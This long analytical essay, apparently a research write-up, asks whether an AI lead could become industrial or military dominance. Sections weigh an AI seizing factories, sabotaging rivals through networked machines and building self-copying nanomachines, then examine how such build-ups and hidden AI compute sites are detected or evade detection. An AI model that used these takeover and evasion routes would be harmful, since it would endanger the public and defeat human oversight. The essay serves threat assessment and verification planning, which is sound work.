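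**Knowledge that nobody has written down** makes seizing a plant much less useful than buying one with its staff. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Holmes (2026) similarly argues in *AI manufacturing must start with workers* that, in factories generally, a searchable manual cannot preserve everything an experienced worker knows.

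Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the specialists' work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. The first answer is convincing only for plants where AI worked before the takeover. The second involves the delay that the AI was trying to avoid, since one experiment in an advanced fab can take about 90 days. Decades still seems too long for an AI that could study every machine's records, but a seized fab could easily be out of use for a year or more.

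### Acting through software

An AI can act on the physical world in less than a second through a machine that takes instructions over a network. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that people already operate factories, drive cars and control robots remotely. An AI with access to that equipment could do the same.

Improving the software that controls existing machines avoids hiring, travel and construction, but the equipment still works at its own speed. If a plant already runs at 80% of its capacity, perfect control can raise its output by only 25%. A software improvement can reach every compatible machine at once, so the first gains could spread across an industry in days. Once those machines were running at full capacity, more output would require more machines.

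Many factories would also need some physical work before an AI could run them. Holmes cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large manufacturers, in which 29% reported using AI or machine learning across a facility or a network of facilities. The others may still have networked machines, but in many plants the equipment an AI needed probably wouldn't be connected. Even in a well-connected plant, Lee expects machines to do 99% of some jobs while a person stays nearby for the remaining 1%.

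Software can stop production much faster than it can increase it. An interruption takes effect at once, while repairs and restarts take as long as usual. An AI could therefore hold rivals back by disrupting their production long before it could build anything of its own, but it would still need working industry somewhere to benefit from the disruption.

Work done entirely on computers can also pay for the other routes. An AI could earn money by programming and use it to hire people or rent machines the same day, as long as it could find someone to accept the job.

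### Small machines that copy themselves

Small things can grow faster than large ones because they have more surface for their weight. A machine shrunk to a tenth of its length in every direction has a hundredth of the surface and a thousandth of the volume, so each gram has ten times as much surface for taking in materials and losing heat. Partly for this reason, Forethought thinks nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) could eventually double in days or weeks. It also sees some chance that AI will skip the robot stage and go straight to such machines.

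One gram of self-copying machines would need about 40 doublings to reach a million tonnes, the weight of ten million 100-kilogram robots. That takes 80 days if they double every two days, and 80 weeks if they double every two weeks. The idea is very important to the argument about waiting because the calculation includes no conventional factories.

The growth would need an enormous supply of materials, though. One reader of Forethought's essay imagined tiny engineered creatures that double every two days and then combine into larger biological robots. Starting from one gram, they could reach a billion tonnes in 100 days. The last doubling would add 500 million tonnes in two days, about a sixth of the weight of the world's annual grain harvest. Forethought replied that in known cases, metamorphosis changes a single animal and does not combine millions of them. Another reader noted that small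 machines lose much of their advantage when they pile up, because a heap loses heat only through its outer surface.

The time needed to invent the machines is far less certain than their growth rate. A third reader suspected that a superintelligent AI would need "1 lab and a few days". Cotra has written that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or something equally futuristic after a year or two. Lee finds it plausible that the technology would take decades to develop. The difference between 80 days and 80 weeks of growth matters a great deal if the invention takes days, but hardly at all if it takes 20 years.

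Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. The essay accepts that physical things can double very quickly, as insects do, but calls this weak evidence about what AI could build.

The essay proposes choosing one technology and defining it precisely, then making assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. Researchers would then estimate how long those AIs would take. The essay identifies only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that doubles in weeks. For a self-copying machine, the estimate would have to include the number of rounds of experiments and the time each takes.

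Engineers have sometimes worked out a technology long before it existed, and Epoch AI cites this in reply to the objection that the future is too uncertain for this kind of study. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. These examples also show that decades of work can remain after a sound design exists, so a convincing plan for a self-copying machine would not by itself show how soon an AI could build one.

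Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first asking what a billion AIs could do if each matched the best human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If not, smarter AIs might still succeed, but the two sides could then debate which extra ability would make the difference. Until someone does this work, "a few days" and "decades" are both guesses about how long nanotechnology would take, and a forecast that relies on either is much less certain than one based on hired workers and existing machines.

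## Can an industrial build-up be seen, and how much warning does it give?

Outsiders usually notice a large construction site within about a year, because satellites now photograph most of the Earth's land every few days. Working out what the site is for often takes longer, and governments that know its purpose may still fail to stop the project.

Warning time is the time between the detection of a build-up and the moment it yields usable power. If *B* is the time from the start of work to usable power, and *d* is the delay before detection, the warning time is

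*B* − *d*.

Warning time helps only if it is longer than *r*, the time others need to decide on a response and carry it out. If somebody notices a build in month 4, they have 20 months of warning if it takes 24 months, but only two if it takes six. A six-month response would finish 14 months before the longer build is complete and four months after the shorter one. The Colossus data centre took 122 days, so anyone who noticed it in month 4 would have had no warning.

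Usable power can come well after a plant opens, which makes *B* longer. At Hanford, the first plutonium didn't reach the bomb designers until months after the reactor started. If a build-up needs several waves of factories, outsiders who miss the first wave can still detect the second.

### Signs and observers

| Sign | When it appears | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit applications | Before work starts | Local officials, and anyone who searches public records |
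| Equipment orders | Often before work starts | Suppliers, customs officers and spies |
| Job advertisements | Before and during construction | Anyone |
| Cleared land and new roads | In the first weeks | Anyone with free satellite images |
| Buildings, cooling units and power lines | After some months | Buyers of sharper images, and drone pilots |
| Freight | Throughout construction | Hauliers, port staff, neighbours and spies |
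| Heat and electricity use | When the plant starts up | Power companies, and owners of thermal cameras |

Heat and electricity use are hard to hide, but they come too late to give much warning. Orders can give more warning than construction. If a supplier reports an order six months before builders break ground, *d* is minus six months, and a 24-month build gives 30 months of warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. Suppliers have little reason to volunteer information about a good customer, so governments would probably have to require it.

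In the United States, many of these signs are public. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* matches them to free sources, including census data on building permits, official figures on electricity and water, and companies' job pages. A closed country publishes much less, so outsiders depend more on satellites and informers.

### Missile silos in western China

China began building silos for long-range nuclear missiles near the desert city of Yumen in March 2020. Researcher Decker Eveleth discovered them using commercial satellite images, and Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) reported the discovery on 30 June 2021.

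*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains how Eveleth recognised missile silos under construction in China. Builders had put a distinctive shelter over each hole, and researchers had already seen such shelters at a missile training site, where parts of a silo lay in the open. Finding the shelters was harder than recognising them, because they were spread over about 700 square miles and a typical sharp satellite image covers only 30. Eveleth used images from the company Planet, whose satellites photograph wide areas almost daily in less detail.

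Researchers soon found two more fields. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives the dates of the announcements.

| Silo field | Work began | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | About 15 months |
| Hami | March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 4 to 5 months |
| Hanggin Banner | By mid-May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | About 3 months |

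Knowing what to look for probably helped. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee identified the third field from free European images because its layout resembled the others. But the improvement is smaller than it looks in the table. Most of the work at Yumen took place after February 2021, so there was little to see for much of the first year. American intelligence agencies may also have known about the silos before the public did.

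The images did not show how many missiles China planned to put in the silos. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that many would stay empty, to make an enemy waste weapons on them, while Eveleth was neutral. The United States had once considered building 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles for the same reason. Work continued after the silos were publicized, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* reports significant further progress at all three fields. The Chinese government would neither confirm nor deny what they were.

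### Projects that outsiders found late

| Project | Work began | Detection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, under civilian cover | About 1973 | A defector, October 1989 | Foreign inspectors visited in January 1991 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Around 2001 | An exile group, August 2002 | Inspectors visited in February 2003 |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | Between June 2006 and June 2007 | US intelligence, early 2009 | Public exposure in September 2009, inspectors a month later |
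| Indian nuclear tests | Spring 1998 | Satellite images, the night before | India held the tests |

**The Soviet biological weapons programme** stayed hidden longest, although it employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which developed them in what looked like civilian drug and vaccine institutes. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the equipment inside, and a fermenter for anthrax looks much like one for vaccines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years over whether to believe them. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

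An informer also exposed Natanz. The plant's main halls were to be underground, but builders dug them from the surface, leaving enormous pits visible in satellite images to anyone who knew where to look. The exposure helped push Iran to agree in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, though it resumed a few years later.

**Fordow** was harder to recognise because Iran built it inside a mountain. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) dates the first work there to between 2002 and 2004. Brannan (2009) found no construction activity in a June 2006 image but a good deal in a June 2007 image, and concluded that work on the enrichment plant itself began between those dates.

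American intelligence had kept the tunnels under constant surveillance for years but did not see construction that fitted an enrichment plant until early 2009, according to IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009). The delay was therefore about one and a half to almost three years, even though analysts knew exactly where the site was. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* concludes that Western agencies learned only in 2018, from a seized Iranian archive, that the site had begun as part of an earlier nuclear weapons programme.

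When President Obama revealed the Fordow plant, Iran did not deny its existence but said it was for peaceful purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran reveals it has a second uranium plant* (2009). Fordow began enriching uranium at the end of 2011, even though governments had had more than two years of public warning.

**India's tests** needed very little construction. India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and already had a test range at Pokharan. In late 1995, American agencies spotted preparations there, diplomats protested, and India held no test. Best (1998) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that many observers credit the protest with preventing one, but that the protest may also have shown India what American satellites could see.

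Three years later, Indian crews hid their work much better, reportedly by working mostly at night and returning heavy equipment to the same place before morning. India also appears to have used activity at a missile range more than a thousand miles away to attract satellite surveillance, according to Clark (2021). *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reported that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so no analyst responsible for India was on alert when the first clear signs appeared the night before the tests.

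Deception was only part of the reason. India's governing party had promised in its election manifesto to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal, but analysts thought testing them would be irrational. The National Security Archive says that satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had analysed them in time. Retired admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, found that the agencies collected far more images than people could examine. AI could now largely solve that problem by checking every image, but it could not reveal equipment under a roof or work that left no trace.

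Size helped observers in most of these cases, since a silo field or an open pit is hard to miss once someone looks. Burying a project or disguising it as civilian hid its purpose better than its location. Informers mattered most where the buildings looked ordinary, but observers cannot count on someone defecting during a 24-month build. The defector who exposed Biopreparat came about 16 years after it began.

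### The odds of noticing in time

A simple model shows why short builds are so much harder to catch. Suppose analysts examine a region once a month and have a 20% chance of recognising a suspicious site each time. The chance that they recognise it within *k* months is

1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>.

Observers who need *r* months to respond must recognise a build-up at least *r* months before it yields usable power. The table compares response times of two and nine months. Nine months is roughly the time between American intelligence recognising Fordow and inspectors arriving there.

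| Build time | Chance of timely detection, 2-month response | Chance of timely detection, 9-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 99% | 96% |
| 12 months | 89% | 49% |
| 6 months | 59% | 0% |

A slow response makes little difference if a build takes two years, but it makes detection useless if the build takes six months. A government worried about fast construction might therefore gain more from agreeing on its response in advance than from buying more satellites.

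The model overstates the chance of detecting long builds because it assumes each look is independent. Analysts who decide in the first month that a site is a warehouse will probably still think so in the second. Years of watching Fordow did not produce the near certainty that the formula would predict.

### AI data centres

AI data centres are among the easiest industrial sites to watch. Epoch AI (2025) launched a public tracker of the large ones in November 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the company SemiAnalysis also tracks them but sells its results to businesses.

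Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They look for cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. When a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

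They can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where they had a reference figure, their estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of it. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. An early estimate for a Microsoft building was 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for its size.

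Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for a research institute working largely from public sources. But its searches usually start with a news report, company announcement or existing database, so the figure doesn't measure how well anyone could find a site whose owner wanted to hide it. The database probably misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

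Cleared land gives useful warning of a new site. The fastest large sites take just over a year from construction to operation, so an observer who notices the clearing within three months has at least nine months' warning. A company that moves chips into an existing building gives no such sign.

### Finding hidden AI projects

Proposed international agreements to limit dangerous AI development would work only if countries could detect cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines early warning as detection before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. By that standard, finding a site after its owner has trained a powerful model there is too late, even if the owner has not yet used the model.

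*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and examines how small a site would have to be for outsiders to miss it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What the site looks like from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
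| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. This rests on one test of an image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites, but a determined cheat could also make a site harder to detect than those in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

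Even a good classifier would create a lot of work for inspectors. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, they would have to rule out 10,000 sites.

The blind spot also grows as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could do about ten times as much computing as one can now.

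Some proposals would therefore depend more on tracking chips than on finding buildings. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), countries would monitor the power use, heat and network traffic of data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring under the agreement would start at clusters of 16 H100s, 625 times smaller than those satellites can reliably find. Tracking new chips is much easier than finding clusters this small because the supply chain is concentrated. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Building an advanced fab in secret would currently be impractical because of its size and complexity.

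Existing chips are a bigger problem. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If each needed as much power as an H100, a million chips would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. A single site drawing that much would be very hard to hide, but if the chips were spread evenly across 1,000 buildings, each building would draw only 1.3 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at training AI across many smaller clusters.

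The AI Futures Project estimated how much AI computing power China could secretly obtain, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, in its scenario of an agreement between the two countries. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total, with 80% confidence. It assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides acted competently. The project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

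Even a small share of the world's computing power could be a lot. The median estimate in that discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. But to gain material power, a secret project would also need robots, weapons or factories, which are harder to fit into a container. The proposals are mostly for detecting the AI earlier, when a response is easier but the signs are smaller.

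Nuclear inspections offer a rough standard for detection odds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. At that rate, if there were ten secret projects, the chance that at least one escaped detection would be about 65%. A 90% detection rate may therefore be too low where a single success could be disastrous.

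Combining detection methods makes a project more likely to be discovered. If satellites, supplier records and informers each had an independent 50% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. The chances often aren't independent, since a government that hides a site from satellites will probably also screen its staff and buy equipment through front companies.

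The record of nuclear treaty monitoring gives some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that the strongest monitoring systems had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. It also found that weaker earlier systems missed major violations, partly because inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Undetected cheating would not appear in either record.

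The stronger systems for monitoring AI do not yet exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance, some aimed at secret projects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware. Because monitoring systems also take time to build, a government that starts building one when it first sees a suspicious site will probably finish too late.

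### Knowing a plant's purpose and acting on it

Iran's newest mountain site shows that analysts can detect construction without knowing its purpose. Cook (2026) reports in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that visible work near Behjatabad began in December 2025. When analysts publicised the site 11 months later, in late November 2026, it had a perimeter wall and at least four active tunnel entrances. One analyst thought it might be a missile base, while the Institute for Science and International Security said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

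The period when a building's purpose is easiest to identify can also be short. L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* reports that the skeleton of a new structure at Iran's Parchin military complex was visible on 12 October 2025. Four months later, by 16 February 2026, builders had covered it with what experts believe is concrete.

An AI could build a factory openly by working through an ordinary company, applying for permits and announcing how many jobs the plant would create. People would know about the plant from the first day but would have no reason to object, so *d* has to be the time until somebody recognises the danger. If that happens in month 23 of a 24-month build, the warning time is one month, even if satellites photographed the site throughout.

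Governments could avoid some of this difficulty by basing rules on size instead of purpose. For example, they could inspect every robot factory above a certain capacity, as the AI treaty would monitor every large enough cluster of chips. Owners of harmless plants would then bear some of the cost, and an AI could divide its production among plants just below the limit. Dividing production would probably slow the work and give more people a chance to notice it.

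Those who expect construction to give useful warning can argue that an unfinished plant is vulnerable. A government can refuse it electricity, suppliers can withhold machines, and an army can destroy it before it produces anything. If the plant lacked a transformer, an AI's speed would not help much. India's cancelled test in 1995 and Iran's suspension in 2003 suggest that detection followed by pressure can at least buy time.

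But a government may see a threat for years without stopping it. In 2020, Iran announced an underground plant near Natanz, at a site now known as Pickaxe Mountain. International inspectors asked for access but have reportedly never received an answer, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. The site lies up to 100 metres under granite, and Cook reports that even the largest American bunker-busting bombs might not destroy it. American aircraft bombed Fordow and Natanz in June 2025 but did not strike Pickaxe Mountain. Builders have since strengthened its tunnel entrances, which has made an attack harder.

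Part of the delay in responding comes from disagreement over how much evidence is enough. War on the Rocks compares AI agreements with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the two sides could not agree how many inspections to allow. They chose their numbers based on how much doubt was politically acceptable, not on what seismographs could detect, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A robot factory would raise a harder version of this problem, because governments would have to decide whether to stop a profitable and apparently legal business before anyone could prove it was dangerous.

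## How much of a lead survives the wait?

A six-month lead in AI gives a small advantage in material power if industry takes a year to double, and an enormous one if it takes a month. Suppose two rivals begin with equally large industries and grow equally fast, but the follower starts later by a time *D*. If the doubling time is *T*, the leader's industry is

2<sup>*D*/*T*</sup>

times as large as the follower's for as long as both keep growing at that rate.

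| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

With today's production methods, an automated industry would probably double in about a year, so the top row is the best guide to the early stages. A follower that starts with more industry can cancel the lead. If it starts with twice as many factories, the leader needs a head start of one doubling time to match it.

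Construction lags can also reverse a lead. If the leader takes *B*<sub>L</sub> months to open its first factories and the follower takes *B*<sub>F</sub>, the leader's head start in production is

*D* + *B*<sub>F</sub> − *B*<sub>L</sub>.

If a leader needs 24 months to build its factories, a rival that starts 3 months later but builds in 8 will open its factories 13 months earlier. If those factories double the rival's industry every year, that industry will be about twice as large by the time the leader's factories open. The 24 months fits Denain and Rivière's estimate for most Western countries, and the 8 months fits their estimate for China at its fastest. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, discusses whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI (AI that can do any work people can) but win the race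 to industrial dominance. On these figures, it could. The leader's best response would be to refit existing plants instead of building new ones. If that took eight months, it would keep its three-month lead.

### How far ahead are the best models?

Most public measurements of AI leads compare closed models, which are available only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a public closed model had first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three.

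The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index with earlier closed ones. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in its own tests, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

If industry doubled once a year, a leader three months ahead would have 19% more industry than the follower, and a leader seven months ahead would have 50% more. The true lead may be longer than comparisons of released models suggest, because companies can use a model privately before releasing it, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The private lead is the public gap plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does. If the public gap is three months, and the leader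 waits five months before release and the follower one, the private lead is seven months.

Public tests can also make the follower look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests. The gap looks smaller on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored Kimi at 55, ahead of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

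A leading company's nearest rival is usually another closed developer, and its lead over that rival can be close to zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Countries differ much more in hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, and that the amount added each quarter doubles every nine months. If China's total also doubled every nine months, it would take a little over two years to reach the current American figure, which is much longer than China's lag in models. A country with equally good AI but a seventh of the chips could run far fewer copies.

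Even a short lead can matter a great deal if the leader has passed an important threshold and the follower has not. In April 2026, an AI model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two models, with their safeguards turned off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A lead of a few months could therefore decide whether an attacker can get into a particular network.

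### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead that stays at 1.4 to 1 would probably not let anyone dominate the world. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the lead might grow. If automation makes growth accelerate as an economy gets bigger, a larger economy will grow faster than a smaller one and could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

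Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's output at the start and *k* sets the pace. Turning both sides upside down gives 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*<sub>0</sub> − *kt*. Every country's 1/*Y* therefore falls by the same amount in the same time, which makes it easy to compare two economies. The table starts with a leader that has 60% of world output.

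| Leader's output | Output of everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's share hardly changes during the first doubling, and the leader has to grow about a hundredfold before its share reaches 98%. Physical delays limit how far growth can accelerate, and once both sides are growing at the fastest rate their construction lags allow, their shares stop changing.

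**Trade** raises the share of world output a leader needs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow without them, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. (Multiplying American output by eight while everyone else's stayed the same would give 73%. The share itself couldn't rise eightfold, since it starts at a quarter.) The United States and its allies already have more than half.

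No country can make everything it needs, though. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share. Everyone would recover in 11 days if output doubled every week, but recovery would take 19 months if it doubled every year. The example also depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. If only the leader's output fell to a third, it would drop from 60 to 20 while the others stayed at 40, and by the same equation the others would then outgrow the leader.

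The partners in a bloc might also worry that some of them would be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

**The spread of technology** is the objection Davidson finds most convincing. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, by taking apart a robot or training their own AI on the answers of a model they rent. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. American AI might therefore design robots that German workers build in German factories. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated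 effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world, starting with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on advanced AI. Everyone else owns $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital nine times, or once a month. At one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years. Davidson first thought monthly doubling soon after AGI was unlikely, but later found it more plausible because AI might improve its own software a great deal before the industrial growth began.

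Military dominance might require much less than 98% of world output. Forethought's podcast discusses the idea that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology. Economies have historically doubled about every 30 years. If industry doubled every year, a one-year head start would give a country twice its rival's output. But a country can also have twice the output because it has twice the people, and twice as many ordinary factories would not give it weapons from 30 years in the future unless it had also done the research.

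### RAND's model of a growing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, studies when a lead grows and when it fades. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in AI quality (*x*), in how widely their economies use AI (*z*) and in computing hardware (*h*). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the blocs are equal on that measure.

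After the initial advantages have faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change according to

*x*′ = *λ*<sub>*x*</sub>*x* + *βz*

*z*′ = *ρx* + *λ*<sub>*z*</sub>*z*.

When *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> is negative, the quality gap tends to close as knowledge spreads. A value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. *β* measures how much the AI improves when it is used more widely, and *ρ* measures how much its use grows when it improves. When hardware is scarce, the size of the hardware gap limits the benefit of wider use. The hardware gap closes at a rate set by *λ*<sub>*h*</sub>, but widens when the leader invests its extra income, and *μ* measures the strength of this widening effect. The conditions in the table are for economies where investment responds quickly.

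| Mechanism | How the lead grows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> > 0 |
| Development flywheel | Using AI produces data that improve it, which leads to more use | *βρ* > *λ*<sub>*x*</sub>*λ*<sub>*z*</sub> |
| Hardware moat | Extra income buys hardware, which allows more use | *βμ* > *λ*<sub>*x*</sub>(*λ*<sub>*h*</sub> + *μ*) |

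In one of Sytsma's examples, *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> and *λ*<sub>*z*</sub> are both −0.2, so each gap would close fairly quickly by itself. But *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far above 0.04, the product of *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> and *λ*<sub>*z*</sub>, so the lead grows even though knowledge spreads.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The table gives the percentage of them in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

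| Length of initial advantage | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the gap tended to close. Slow investment made extreme gaps less common within the 20 years, but Sytsma concludes that it mainly delays a growing lead and cannot stop one when hardware is plentiful. That conclusion follows from the equations, in which AI quality and use don't depend on ordinary factories and machines. The conclusion would not hold if better AI required factories that were still under construction.

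The percentages also depend heavily on the values Sytsma allowed for *λ*<sub>*x*</sub>. The simulations drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of them assumed that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5% of the others did, almost all through the hardware moat. To get the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's gain from automated research would remain after imitation by rivals. If half as much remained, the limit would be about 0.26. The model therefore shows how much the outcome depends on imitation, but it doesn't estimate how fast rivals would imitate the leader.

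It also gives the leader an early advantage in AI, deployment and hardware at once. So it doesn't cover a leader that has the best AI but builds the slowest, which would be the most interesting case here. Its other assumptions include that AI can replace any human worker, that nobody loses control of it, and that there is no third bloc that could change sides.

Even so, the model's timescales are useful for comparison. A summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years to a hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some runs took only three years. A follower would usually have time to build several rounds of factories.

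Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's chips, supplies and infrastructure once its income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Starting the restrictions earlier generally helped more than making them stricter.

### Can followers copy fast enough?

Imitation eroded most past technological leads, but both sides did their research at human speed. If the leader's research runs 100 times faster and the follower has only people, a product that takes a year to copy will be a century out of date, measured by the human pace of research. Spying would probably get harder too, since AIs would do the secret work and few people would know enough to leak it.

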